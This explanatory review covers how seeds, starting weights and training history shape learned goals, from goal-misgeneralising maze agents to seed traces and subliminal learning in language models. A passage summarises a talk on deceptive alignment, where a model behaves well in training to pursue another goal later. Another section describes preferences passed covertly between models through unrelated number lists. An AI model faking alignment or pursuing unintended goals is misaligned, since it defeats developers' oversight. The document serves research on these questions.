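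## Agents that score alike but pursue different goals

Two agents can earn the same reward in training and still pursue different goals elsewhere, like the maze agents that navigated equally well but chose different objects. Their training scores would then not show any influence the starting weights had on their goals.

### When several goals earn the same reward

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines *goal misgeneralisation* as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has instead lost its skills. In the paper's best-known example, an agent learned a platform game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. The *International AI Safety Report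 2026* uses the same example to explain how AI systems can acquire goals their developers did not intend.

In the paper's yellow-line maze, "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" earned identical rewards during training. When the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 tests, excluding cases where the line blocked its way to the gem.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the condition formally. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies in every situation that training covers. Training may then produce an agent that optimises the unintended objective in situations that training did not cover. The result does not predict which objective the agent will learn. Langosco et al. (2021) expect agents to favour goals that are easier to learn, for example because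 they depend on simpler features or bring more frequent feedback.

To tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill, the team compared how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal and if it were following an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, they tested a policy that walked to where the goal had been in training. Its path was about 8 million times as probable if it was heading for a goal as if it was following an arbitrary policy. Another policy, which got stuck when its starting position changed, was better explained as arbitrary.

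Even within a single agent, the policy and the critic may learn different goals. In the platform game, the critic gave the highest value to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent walked through it in all 114 tests. The policy had apparently learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

More varied training can remove the ambiguity. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. If the informative levels are rarer, an agent loses little average reward by ignoring them. For example, an agent that gets no reward on one level in 1,000 loses only 0.1% of its average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore trains agents to limit their worst shortfall from the best possible result on any level. It proves that this objective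 rules out goal misgeneralisation in its setting, while approximately maximising average reward does not. In grid-world tests, the practical versions of the method were more robust but did not always find the ideal policy.

### Retraining over a thousand maze agents

The Langosco team reported that the failures were consistent across several random seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this by training over 1,000 agents, and found a flaw in the original maze. Shrinking the image to the 64 by 64 pixels the agent sees made the red line invisible about half the time and the gem invisible about 20% of the time, so an agent that went for the gem may not have seen the line.

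They redrew the objects in pure colours, used only small mazes and removed dead ends, so that an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. A training run then took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes for each pair of objects. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

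| Goal in training | Background | Agents | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Textured | 100 | Red line or yellow gem | Most strongly preferred the gem; several had no preference |
| Yellow line | Textured | The same 100 | Green line or yellow gem | Many preferred the line, others the gem |
| Yellow line | Black | 100 | Red line or green line | Roughly even split; many had no strong preference |
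| Red line | Black | 100 | Yellow line or red gem | Roughly even split |
| White line | Black | 512 | 11 pairs of objects | A few agents with unique preferences |

Another 200 agents trained on grey backgrounds, where more of them lost their skill in the tests.

Most of these results fit the colour-channel explanation, in which an agent finds the yellow line through either its red or its green component. The red and green lines may have given such different results in the first two rows because the background textures are not spread evenly over the three channels. On black backgrounds, the two tests gave much more similar results.

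The explanation is incomplete, however. In a regression, an agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variance in its preference between a red line and a yellow gem. If the explanation were complete, it would account for almost all of the variance. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well as colour.

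The agents trained on a red line are harder to explain. About half later preferred a yellow line and half a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected all the agents to learn the same thing, because a red line on a black background appears only in the red channel. The yellow line and the red gem are equally bright in that channel and differ there only in shape, so the choice of channel cannot explain the split. The researchers leave it as an open problem.

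### One agent in 512

A white line is visible in all three colour channels, which gives agents more ways to find it. Of the 512 agents trained on a white line, only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were a single pure colour. Two agents seemed to ignore the blue channel.

Measurement error cannot explain Agent-439's preference, because a preference measured over 1,000 test mazes is accurate to within about 3 percentage points. It probably does explain another oddity, an agent that slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, with all its preferences between 45% and 50%. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also searched 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, so it is not surprising that some agent stood out.

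The true rate of agents like Agent-439 is uncertain, because one case in 512 is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. If the rate were 1 in 512, a researcher would have a 1% chance of seeing at least one such agent after training five agents, and an 18% chance after training 100.

### The experiment that would isolate the weights

The seed in these experiments set both the starting weights and the training mazes, so the results show that retraining can change an agent's goal but not that the starting weights were responsible.

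Runs can split in this way even when they have the same starting weights. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes image models that learned to judge whether two shapes are the same. All runs of a model began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in how the training examples were grouped and ordered. In two setups, most of the five runs did well on three sets of unfamiliar images, but one or two did much worse on all three.

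To separate the causes in the maze, researchers would need one seed for the starting weights, another for the mazes and a third for the agent's random actions. They could then vary only the first seed, with a control in which a single weight changes very slightly, to see whether an agent's goal is sensitive to its starting weights.

To test whether the starting weights predict the goal, researchers could draw 50 sets of starting weights and train two agents from each set, using different mazes and random actions for each agent. The correlation between paired agents' preferences for the green line would estimate the share of the variance in that preference that the starting weights explain. If the true share were zero, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.14, so a correlation of 0.4 would be clear evidence that the starting weights matter. At 40 minutes per run, the 100 runs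 would take about 67 hours on one processor.

Researchers could test this using less compute by training ten new agents from Agent-439's starting weights on new mazes. If the starting weights were irrelevant and the preference occurred in 1 run in 512, the chance that two or more of the ten would share it would be about 1 in 6,000. Even at a rate of 1 in 90, the chance would be only about 1 in 200. Two such agents would therefore be strong evidence that the starting weights made the preference more likely.

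### Starting weights that carry an earlier goal

Brown and Young varied what agents had learned before their last stage of training. The agents moved through 8 by 8 mazes, earning a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and losing 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. Twelve agents each learned one goal, which was a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue. Copies of each agent then learned one of the eight red or black goals, which gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in total.

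The tests covered all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. Each agent faced each pair in 100 mazes, where it could reach either object first or reach neither within 200 steps.

Most agents ranked these objects consistently, although nothing in training required them to. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as σ(score of A − score of B), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure measures how consistent an agent's choices are with one another, not how well its training history predicts them.

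An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the red cross. To check whether this pattern held across all the two-stage agents, Brown and Young compared agents whose first goals differed in one feature. Agents valued a feature much more if it had appeared in their first goal, even if the second goal lacked it.

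When two goals shared a feature, the order in which an agent learned them mattered. If an agent had first learned another red shape, training on a red cross made it value red more but taught it much less about crosses. Agents often valued the cross shape less if it came in the second goal than if it came in the first. Brown and Young saw no strong order effects between goals with no common feature.

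Every copy began its second stage with weights from the first, so these results show a dependence on inherited weights, not on the original random ones.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. In the simplest version, each number is the value of one feature, and an object's value v is the sum of its features' values. The simulated agent reaches its training goal with probability e^v/(1 + e^v). Training raises v until it equals 1/τ, where τ is the strength of an entropy bonus. If all features are equally easy to learn, a stage of training changes a feature's value by

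(1/τ − v) / (number of features in the goal)

if the goal has that feature, and by nothing if it does not. Here v is the goal's value before the stage begins.

The table gives the result for 1/τ = 2, with all values starting at zero.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cross, then blue diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
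| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Blue and diamond keep their value in the second row because training on a red cross never changes them. In the fourth row, the red cross already has a value of 1 when the second stage begins. Training needs to add only 1 more, split equally between red and cross, so the agent values crosses half as much as it would without the first stage. The two-weight model keeps traces of its start for the same reason.

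The full model adds a matrix that makes some features easier to learn than others and lets training on one feature affect another. It uses the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, some of which trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. With the fitted matrix and values starting at zero, an agent trained on a red cross gets about two thirds of the goal's value from the cross's shape and one third from its colour.

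Brown and Young link this preference for shape to the type of image-processing network they used. But the agents in the yellow-line maze had the same broad type, a convolutional network, and mostly followed colour. Which feature an agent follows therefore depends on other details too, such as how the objects are drawn.

The next table shows how often three versions of the model predicted which object an agent preferred. The last column leaves out episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

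| What the model uses | All outcomes (%) | Choices between the two objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages, in order | 87.7 | 79.0 |
| Both stages, ignoring order | 87.1 | 78.6 |
| Last stage only | 77.3 | 71.7 |

Knowing the first goal improved the predictions by 7 to 10 points, while knowing the order added less than 1 point. These figures come from the data used to fit the model, but the model's errors barely increased when Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories. A version fitted only to single-stage agents also predicted the preferences of two-stage agents much better than a version that ignored the first stage.

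The results also give a rough limit on how much the seed could have mattered. The loss, which is 0 for perfect predictions, was 0.368 for uniform guessing, 0.151 for the full model and 0.092 for scores fitted separately to every agent and object. Training history therefore gave 79% of the improvement over guessing that separate scores gave. The remaining 21% includes everything the model misses, such as effects of the seed and unusual combinations of features. The limit is rough because agents with the same first goal often shared the same first-stage network, and the model may have counted some of that network's quirks as effects of training history.

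In the model, two agents with the same training history always have the same preferences. It predicts that an agent trained on a yellow line would value red and green equally, but many of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents relied mainly on one of them. Brown and Young's agents did not face this tie, because their red, blue and green each occupy a single colour channel. Perhaps training history and the network's biases determine which feature an agent relies on when the features differ in how easy they are to learn, and the seed determines it when they are about equally easy. An experiment could test this by varying the seed in both cases.

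### High and low path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes two opposing views of how training shapes a model. In the high path dependence view, what a model learns early largely determines what it becomes, and small changes to the training process can lead to a different model. In the low path dependence view, similar training runs produce essentially the same model, regardless of what happens along the way.

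| Question | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| What happens on retraining with a new seed? | The model may generalise differently | The model generalises in much the same way |
| Does an early check predict the final model? | Yes, because early features persist | Often not, because later training can replace them |
| Can a small early intervention change the outcome? | Yes | It probably fades |
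| How can one work out a model's final goal? | Trace which features the network learns first and what they lead to | Ask which solution the training method favours overall, for example the simplest |

High path dependence would help developers who want to inspect or correct a model early, but it would also give less reason to expect another laboratory's slightly different version to be equally safe. The post takes no firm side and notes that these properties might not occur together.

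*How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the transcript of a talk, applies both views to a model that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue another goal later. Assuming high path dependence, the speaker asks how many steps lead to such a model and how much each step improves performance. Assuming low path dependence, the speaker asks whether such a model is simpler than one with the intended goal. The speaker leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers both views, and positions in between, plausible.

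The talk's evidence for the high view includes the large differences between reinforcement-learning runs, as well as an experiment on BERT, a language model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, 2019) trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the data and the random starting weights of a small output layer. The copies' accuracy on ordinary examples was between 83.6% and 84.8%, but on one kind of unfamiliar example it ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

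A commenter on the path-dependence post offers a simpler demonstration. A small network that trained with a penalty on large weights for its first 100 steps learned a different boundary between two classes than one that never had the penalty. The difference lasted for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty ended.

The main evidence for the low view is *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later switches to an exact general method. On some arithmetic tasks, the early solution seems to have no effect on the final one. *Same features, different encodings* compares grokking with steadier learning on three simple tasks and suggests a middle position, in which networks learn the same features by both routes but encode them differently.

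The talk also cites research by Mingard and colleagues, who compared gradient descent with drawing random weights until a network fit the data. The two methods found a given solution with similar probability. This suggests that the details of gradient descent matter little, not that every run finds the same solution. If half of the random networks that fit the yellow-line task used the red channel and half used the green, networks trained by gradient descent would split the same way.

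Part of the dispute is over what counts as path dependence. One commenter points out that nearly all random starting weights could lead to the same result, while a deliberate early change, such as altering those weights, could still lead to a different one. Another agrees that this is possible but would not call it path dependence.

How much the starting weights matter may also depend on the training process. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* argues that further training is less path-dependent when a model's earlier training ran closer to completion. Another commenter expects the largest effects where a model's behaviour influences its own training data, as in reinforcement learning.

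### Both views and the maze agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results fit the high view's prediction about retraining, but only for some pairs of objects. Any claim about whether training is path-dependent therefore has to specify the behaviour.

The high view could also explain the split. An agent that can find the line through one channel already earns the reward, so it gains little from learning to use the other. The experiment cannot confirm this because it tested only finished agents. Researchers could save checkpoints during training and test when each agent's preference appears and how often it changes afterwards. An early preference that rarely changed would support the high view.

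Brown and Young's results partly support both views. Preferences from the first stage persisted, and a feature learned early could reduce what the agent learned later, as the high path dependence view predicts. Yet 57 numbers were enough to predict most preferences, and including the order of the stages improved the predictions very little. These results could suggest fairly low path dependence if we treat both goals together as the training data, but they show clear path dependence if we consider only the second stage, because agents with the same final goal behaved differently.

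The two views differ more sharply on what longer training would do. In Brown and Young's model, values from the first stage never fade, because training stops changing anything once the new goal is valuable enough. But they mention that much longer training might make earlier values less important, as grokking would suggest. To test whether the first goal fades, one could run the second stage for 30 million steps instead of 3 million, with and without weight decay, and repeat the 276 tests during training.

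## Language models trained from different random weights

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Pretraining usually starts from random weights and adjusts them, over billions of tokens, to raise the probability of the token that follows. Models that start from different random weights end up with similar skills and write similar text, but researchers can find traces of the random start inside them.

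### Similar scores, different answers

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, pretrained 45 new language models, nine at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. With the five models that already existed, this gave ten seeds per size. Every run took 143,000 steps on the same 300 billion tokens, and the seed set both the starting weights and the order of the data.

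At each size, the models' accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds, but their individual answers matched less well. Agreement between models settled at a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to 62.5%.

In two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, the loss jumped suddenly during training and the final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average. Summary statistics of these runs' weights differed from those of the other runs long before their accuracy fell. However, the researchers could not reliably predict final accuracy from such statistics until at least 120,000 steps had passed. The starting weights may not have caused these failures, because the data order also differed between runs.

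In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten of the 410-million-weight models for social stereotypes. On one benchmark, the overall scores spanned only 3.94 percentage points, but the scores for stereotypes about physical appearance spanned 19.44. Small categories can produce large gaps by chance. If ten models chose at random between the two sentences in each of 70 pairs, their scores would typically span about 18 points. The ranking of the seeds also kept changing during training, which is further reason to doubt that particular seeds reliably produce more biased models.

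### When the models grow apart

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that these models give to the next token. They used five seeds per size and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as they differ. The models went through four phases:

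| Training steps | Similarity between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Very little; all tokens are still about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | How to use the preceding text |
| 2,000 onwards | Rises slowly in larger models | How to use longer stretches of text |

The models' predictions improved throughout, even while they became less alike. Suppose four words have true probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Two models that both give each word 0.25 have a divergence of 0.19 from the truth and 0 from each other. If one model changes its probabilities to 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other to 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, each model's divergence from the truth falls to 0.03, but the divergence between them rises to 0.10.

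In the last phase, larger models converged again faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. The models came to agree on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens they ended further apart than before training, when their predictions were all nearly uniform.

### Preferences in an untrained model

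The studies above changed the starting weights and the data order together. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined the starting weights directly by testing transformers, the type of network behind most language models, before any training. They gave a small untrained model 2,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded the next token it predicted as most likely for each. The most common prediction came up 58.5 times as often as the most common token in a uniform random sample of the same size.

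The token a model predicted most often depended on the random seed. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, it was token number 23,062 with one seed and 20,694 with another. With the second seed and sequences of 1,024 tokens, the most common token made up 10.2% of all predictions. The effect was much weaker in models built like LLaMA-2, where no token exceeded 0.09%.

The preference arises because the untrained network makes different inputs look alike. Units in a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, pass on positive values and suppress most negative ones, so their average output is positive. The next set of random weights maps this average to the same direction for every input.

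For a ReLU unit whose input follows a standard normal distribution, the average output is 1/√(2π) and the average squared output is 1/2. For two unrelated inputs, the average product of the outputs is the square of the average output, 1/(2π). Dividing this by the average squared output gives an expected cosine similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32. Li and colleagues prove that the similarity approaches 1 as more such layers follow. With tanh, the similarity stays at zero because positive and negative outputs cancel on average.

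Attention layers strengthen the effect. Before training, they roughly average the tokens so far, which preserves the common direction and cancels much of the rest. After one feed-forward layer and an average over T tokens, the expected similarity is

T / (T + π − 1)

which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. These formulas describe simplified layers. In a complete untrained model with 12 layers, the measured similarity was 0.46.

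The output layer then compares the final result with a vector for each token, and the token whose vector best matches the common direction tends to score highest. In 100 untrained models, it did so 76% of the time.

Another bias in untrained transformers is the same for every random draw. Because attention averages over more tokens at later positions, the first token's output varies more than any other's. Trained models often give the first token a large share of their attention whatever its meaning, a pattern called an *attention sink*. When Li and colleagues rescaled the outputs to even out this variation, attention sinks almost disappeared and the model predicted text about as well as before. But the rescaling stayed in place throughout training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the starting state.

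### Recognising a model's random start

Li and colleagues also developed a test, SeedPrint, for whether two models come from the same starting weights. It uses the last hidden layer because training acts less directly on this layer than on the predictions. The test has four steps:

1. Feed both models the same sequences of random vectors and record the values in the last hidden layer.
2. Find the positions in that layer with the highest average values in each model, and keep those that appear on both lists.
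3. For each remaining position, calculate how strongly the two models' values correlate across the inputs.
4. Compare these correlations with those from two tables of random numbers. If they are significantly higher (p < 0.01), conclude that the models are related.

Researchers trained four 12-layer models from different starting weights on the same tokens, about 10 billion of them, in the same order. A test comparing each trained model with its own starting weights gave p-values from 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 6 × 10⁻⁴. Comparing trained models with the starting weights of other models gave p-values from 0.035 to 0.43, so the test identified the right starting weights in every case.

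This is evidence that the starting weights help determine the trained model, but the effect is only a weak correlation in how one hidden layer responds to noise. The p-values may also overstate the evidence, because the test treats the positions in the layer as independent. The contrast between matched and mismatched pairs is more convincing.

The test also linked Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, to a version that had trained on another 500 billion tokens, mostly computer code (p = 0.002). But both models had been through Llama 2's pretraining, so the result shows that inherited weights leave a lasting trace, but does not show that Llama 2's original random weights do.

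### Telling models apart by their text

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's random starting weights can be detected from the text it writes. They trained models with a billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens and had each continue a million snippets of web pages. They then measured how often a classifier could identify which of three models had written a text. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

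The classifier was right 46.1% of the time when the models differed in both starting weights and data order, and 39.9% when they differed only in starting weights. A classifier for six public models from different developers reached 85.0%, against 16.7% for guessing. A simpler classifier that only counted tokens did better when the data order varied than when the starting weights varied, although *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that the two had similar effects on the loss.

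The differences faded with more training. Suzuki and colleagues trained more models on a trillion tokens and repeated the test at six points from 10 billion tokens onwards. The classifier became less accurate as training continued, whether the models differed only in starting weights or only in data order. Weight decay may be one reason. According to the forgetting clock of Das and colleagues, with the settings of the shorter runs, about half of an unconstrained difference between weights would remain after 100 billion tokens, but less than 1% would remain after a trillion.

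These results show that changing only the starting weights changed the text. They don't show that a particular start leaves a recognisable style, because the classifier learned to recognise each model from that model's own text. One test would be to train a classifier on one model's text and see whether it can pick out another model with the same starting weights but a different data order. If it can, the starting weights help determine the style.

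### How a trace can stay out of the text

Two models can produce identical text and still carry internal traces of their different starting weights. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, leaves its outputs unchanged, but SeedPrint could detect the difference because it compares the last hidden layer position by position. The starting weights may influence which position holds which information, and rearranging the positions would not lower the training loss.

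SeedPrint also uses random vectors as inputs. Pretraining only rewards good predictions on real text, so it may leave the model's responses to noise largely unchanged. The two studies covered different amounts of training. SeedPrint traced models back to their random weights after about 10 billion tokens, and Suzuki and colleagues' models were still relatively easy to tell apart at that point. Running both tests on the same models up to a trillion tokens would show whether the internal trace fades too.

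The training data seem to influence a model's predictions at least as much as inherited weights do. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 models 250 factual prompts and compared the 20 most likely next tokens near the end of each network. They measured the overlap between two models as the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either, then subtracted the overlap expected for unrelated prompts. The average was 0.35 for models trained on the same data from different starting weights, 0.33 for models and the checkpoints they were fine-tuned from, and 0.17 for models with no known connection. The first two averages each come from only three pairs, so the small difference between them means little.

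### Passing on a preference through numbers

A model can pass a preference to another model with the same starting weights through training data that seems unrelated to that preference. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, have it continue lists of random numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else. They then train a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these lists. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats much more often than it did before training.

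*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises a theorem that Cloud and colleagues offered to explain the effect. If a teacher and student share their starting weights, under certain conditions imitating the teacher moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the data are about.

The idea follows from the linear approximation used for wide networks. Let both models start at w₀, and let a small amount of training move the teacher to w₀ + δ. On an input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g(x) · δ, where g(x) is the same list of slopes as before. If the student reduces its squared error on x with one small gradient step, its weights change by a positive multiple of

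(g(x) · δ) g(x)

The dot product of this change with δ is a positive multiple of (g(x) · δ)², which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at right angles to it. If the teacher took one gradient step towards loving cats, the student's step would also move it towards loving cats, or at least not away from it.

The two-weight model shows why shared starting weights matter. Suppose a teacher starts with weights (0, 0) and learns to output 1 on the input (1, 1), which changes its weights to (0.5, 0.5). A student then imitates the teacher only on the input (1, 0), where the teacher outputs 0.5.

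| Student's starting weights | Weights after imitation | Output on (1, 1) before | Output on (1, 1) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), same as the teacher | (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | (0.5, −1) | 0 | −0.5 |

Only the first student moves towards the teacher's output of 1 on an input it never trained on.

The theorem is about the relationship between two models, and their shared starting weights matter because a given change to the weights then has the same effect in both. It does not imply that some starting weights produce a preference for cats. The teacher's preference came from an instruction or from training, and a model with different starting weights could learn it equally well. In most of these experiments, the shared weights are those of a pretrained model, not a random draw.

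### Teachers and students with different starts

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that a shared start was necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) agrees. It argues that the teacher's preference changes the numbers it generates in an essentially arbitrary way, and that only a student with nearly the same internal structure can link those changes back to the preference.

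Tang and colleagues tested this with models whose pretraining they could compare exactly. Their Pythia models had 160 million weights and differed in starting weights, data order or both. Their OLMo models had a billion weights and differed in starting weights, training dataset or both. Each student trained on a teacher's numbers, and they counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The gains in the table are the median increases, in percentage points, among those students.

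| What the teacher's and student's base models share | Pythia: students above all controls | Pythia: gain | OLMo: students above all controls | OLMo: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same trained model) | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Random starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data order or text collection only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Some preferences transferred in every condition, so transfer does not require a shared start. A shared start did seem to help in Pythia. Models that began from the same random weights passed on preferences more often, even though they had been pretrained separately on 300 billion tokens in different orders. This shared-start experiment suggests that the random weights still affected how the trained models encoded information. The OLMo models showed no such advantage. The percentages are only a rough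 guide to the strength of transfer, because the experiment used only a few base models and was mainly meant to test whether transfer occurs at all.

Tang and colleagues had to train two of the Pythia models themselves for the comparison, because they found an error in the PolyPythias collection. Its models that supposedly differ only in their starting weights had not used different seeds for those weights. The error affects any study that relied on these models to isolate the effect of the starting weights.

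Shared starting weights are not enough for strong transfer either. When Tang and colleagues copied both teacher and student from the same early checkpoint of a Pythia model, little of the preference passed through the numbers. Transfer rose sharply only with checkpoints from later in pretraining. Nief and colleagues found the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1, although the student was always a copy of the teacher's model. The effect also depended on the instructions that came before each question. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when these instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when there were none.

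Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Transfer was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights and vanished when they trained the whole model. But Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia when training all the weights, so LoRA is not essential. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced the effect with code instead of numbers and traced it to a single direction in the model's internal activity.

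Preferences can also pass between models by a more obvious route, the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote ordinary text and learned to match these probabilities, including the probability of the teacher's favourite animal, even when the text never mentioned it. Preferences passed between models with different starting weights about as well as between copies of the same model. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names sharply reduced transfer between copies but did not eliminate it. In a similar test from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million, almost no transfer remained.

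## Language-model agents that start from a pretrained checkpoint

Language-model agents usually begin reinforcement learning from a model that already writes fluent text, follows instructions and solves some of the training tasks. The knowledge and habits in these starting weights clearly affect how the trained agent behaves. It is less clear which of them remain after reinforcement learning, and how much agents trained from the same checkpoint differ.

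### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the agent close to its starting model. For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) the agent's probability and r(y) the reward. Training then maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent and its starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

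π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y))

Z does not depend on the agent. The remaining sum is the divergence between π and π*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

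With two answers A and B, training multiplies the starting odds by a factor that depends on the difference in reward:

π*(B)/π*(A) = π₀(B)/π₀(A) × e^((r(B) − r(A))/β)

Suppose B earns a reward of 1 and A earns 0.8. The table gives the optimal probability of B, the better answer, for two starting models.

| Penalty β | Start: B has probability 0.01 | Start: B has probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
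| 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| 0.02 | 0.996 | almost 1 |

With β = 0.1, an agent that starts out strongly preferring A still chooses it 93% of the time after perfect training. If the starting probability of an answer is one in a million, even a reward advantage of 1 raises it to only about 2%.

At this optimum, the starting model's behaviour and the rewards fully determine the agent's behaviour on the training prompts. Like L2 Init, the penalty pulls the agent back towards its starting point, but it acts on the agent's answers instead of its weights. It applies only to prompts that appear in training, so the formula does not cover off-distribution behaviour.

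### How an initial preference survives without the penalty

Some agents, including those in *MLToolBench*, are trained with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The highest-reward answer is then optimal whatever the starting model. But an answer that the starting model rarely gives can still take a long time to become common, as in the softmax examples.

GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all earn the same reward. A model that picks the right action 1% of the time has only a 7.7% chance of picking it at least once in a group of eight.

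Mendi and Bent (2026) met this problem in *Why2Speak*, where they trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model, to decide when to speak in a group conversation. In about 15 of every 16 groups of eight samples, all eight earned the same reward. Training barely changed the agent's accuracy, measured with equal weight on speaking and silence. It was 0.536 before training and 0.520 or 0.549 after, depending on which reward was used.

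Mendi and Bent then doubled the group size and made the sampling more random, which cut the share of uninformative groups to about 3 in 16. Performance still plateaued at about the same level, so a shortage of informative groups probably doesn't fully explain the plateau.

### The same training applied to different models

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, after identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 through (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models have about 3 billion weights and started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

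Gandhi and colleagues compared how the models reasoned before training. They counted four habits: checking intermediate results, abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama.

Two separately developed models differ in many other ways too, so the researchers next changed Llama's starting weights by fine-tuning it on a small set of Countdown solutions that displayed the habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance. It did equally well when all the solutions were wrong, provided they displayed the habits. Fine-tuning on empty reasoning or placeholder text of the same length left it at 30 to 35%.

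Llama could also learn the habits from more general text. The researchers trained one copy on 8.3 million tokens of rewritten mathematical web pages that often showed these habits, and another on the same amount of text that rarely showed them. After reinforcement learning, the first copy performed about as well as Qwen, while the second improved little.

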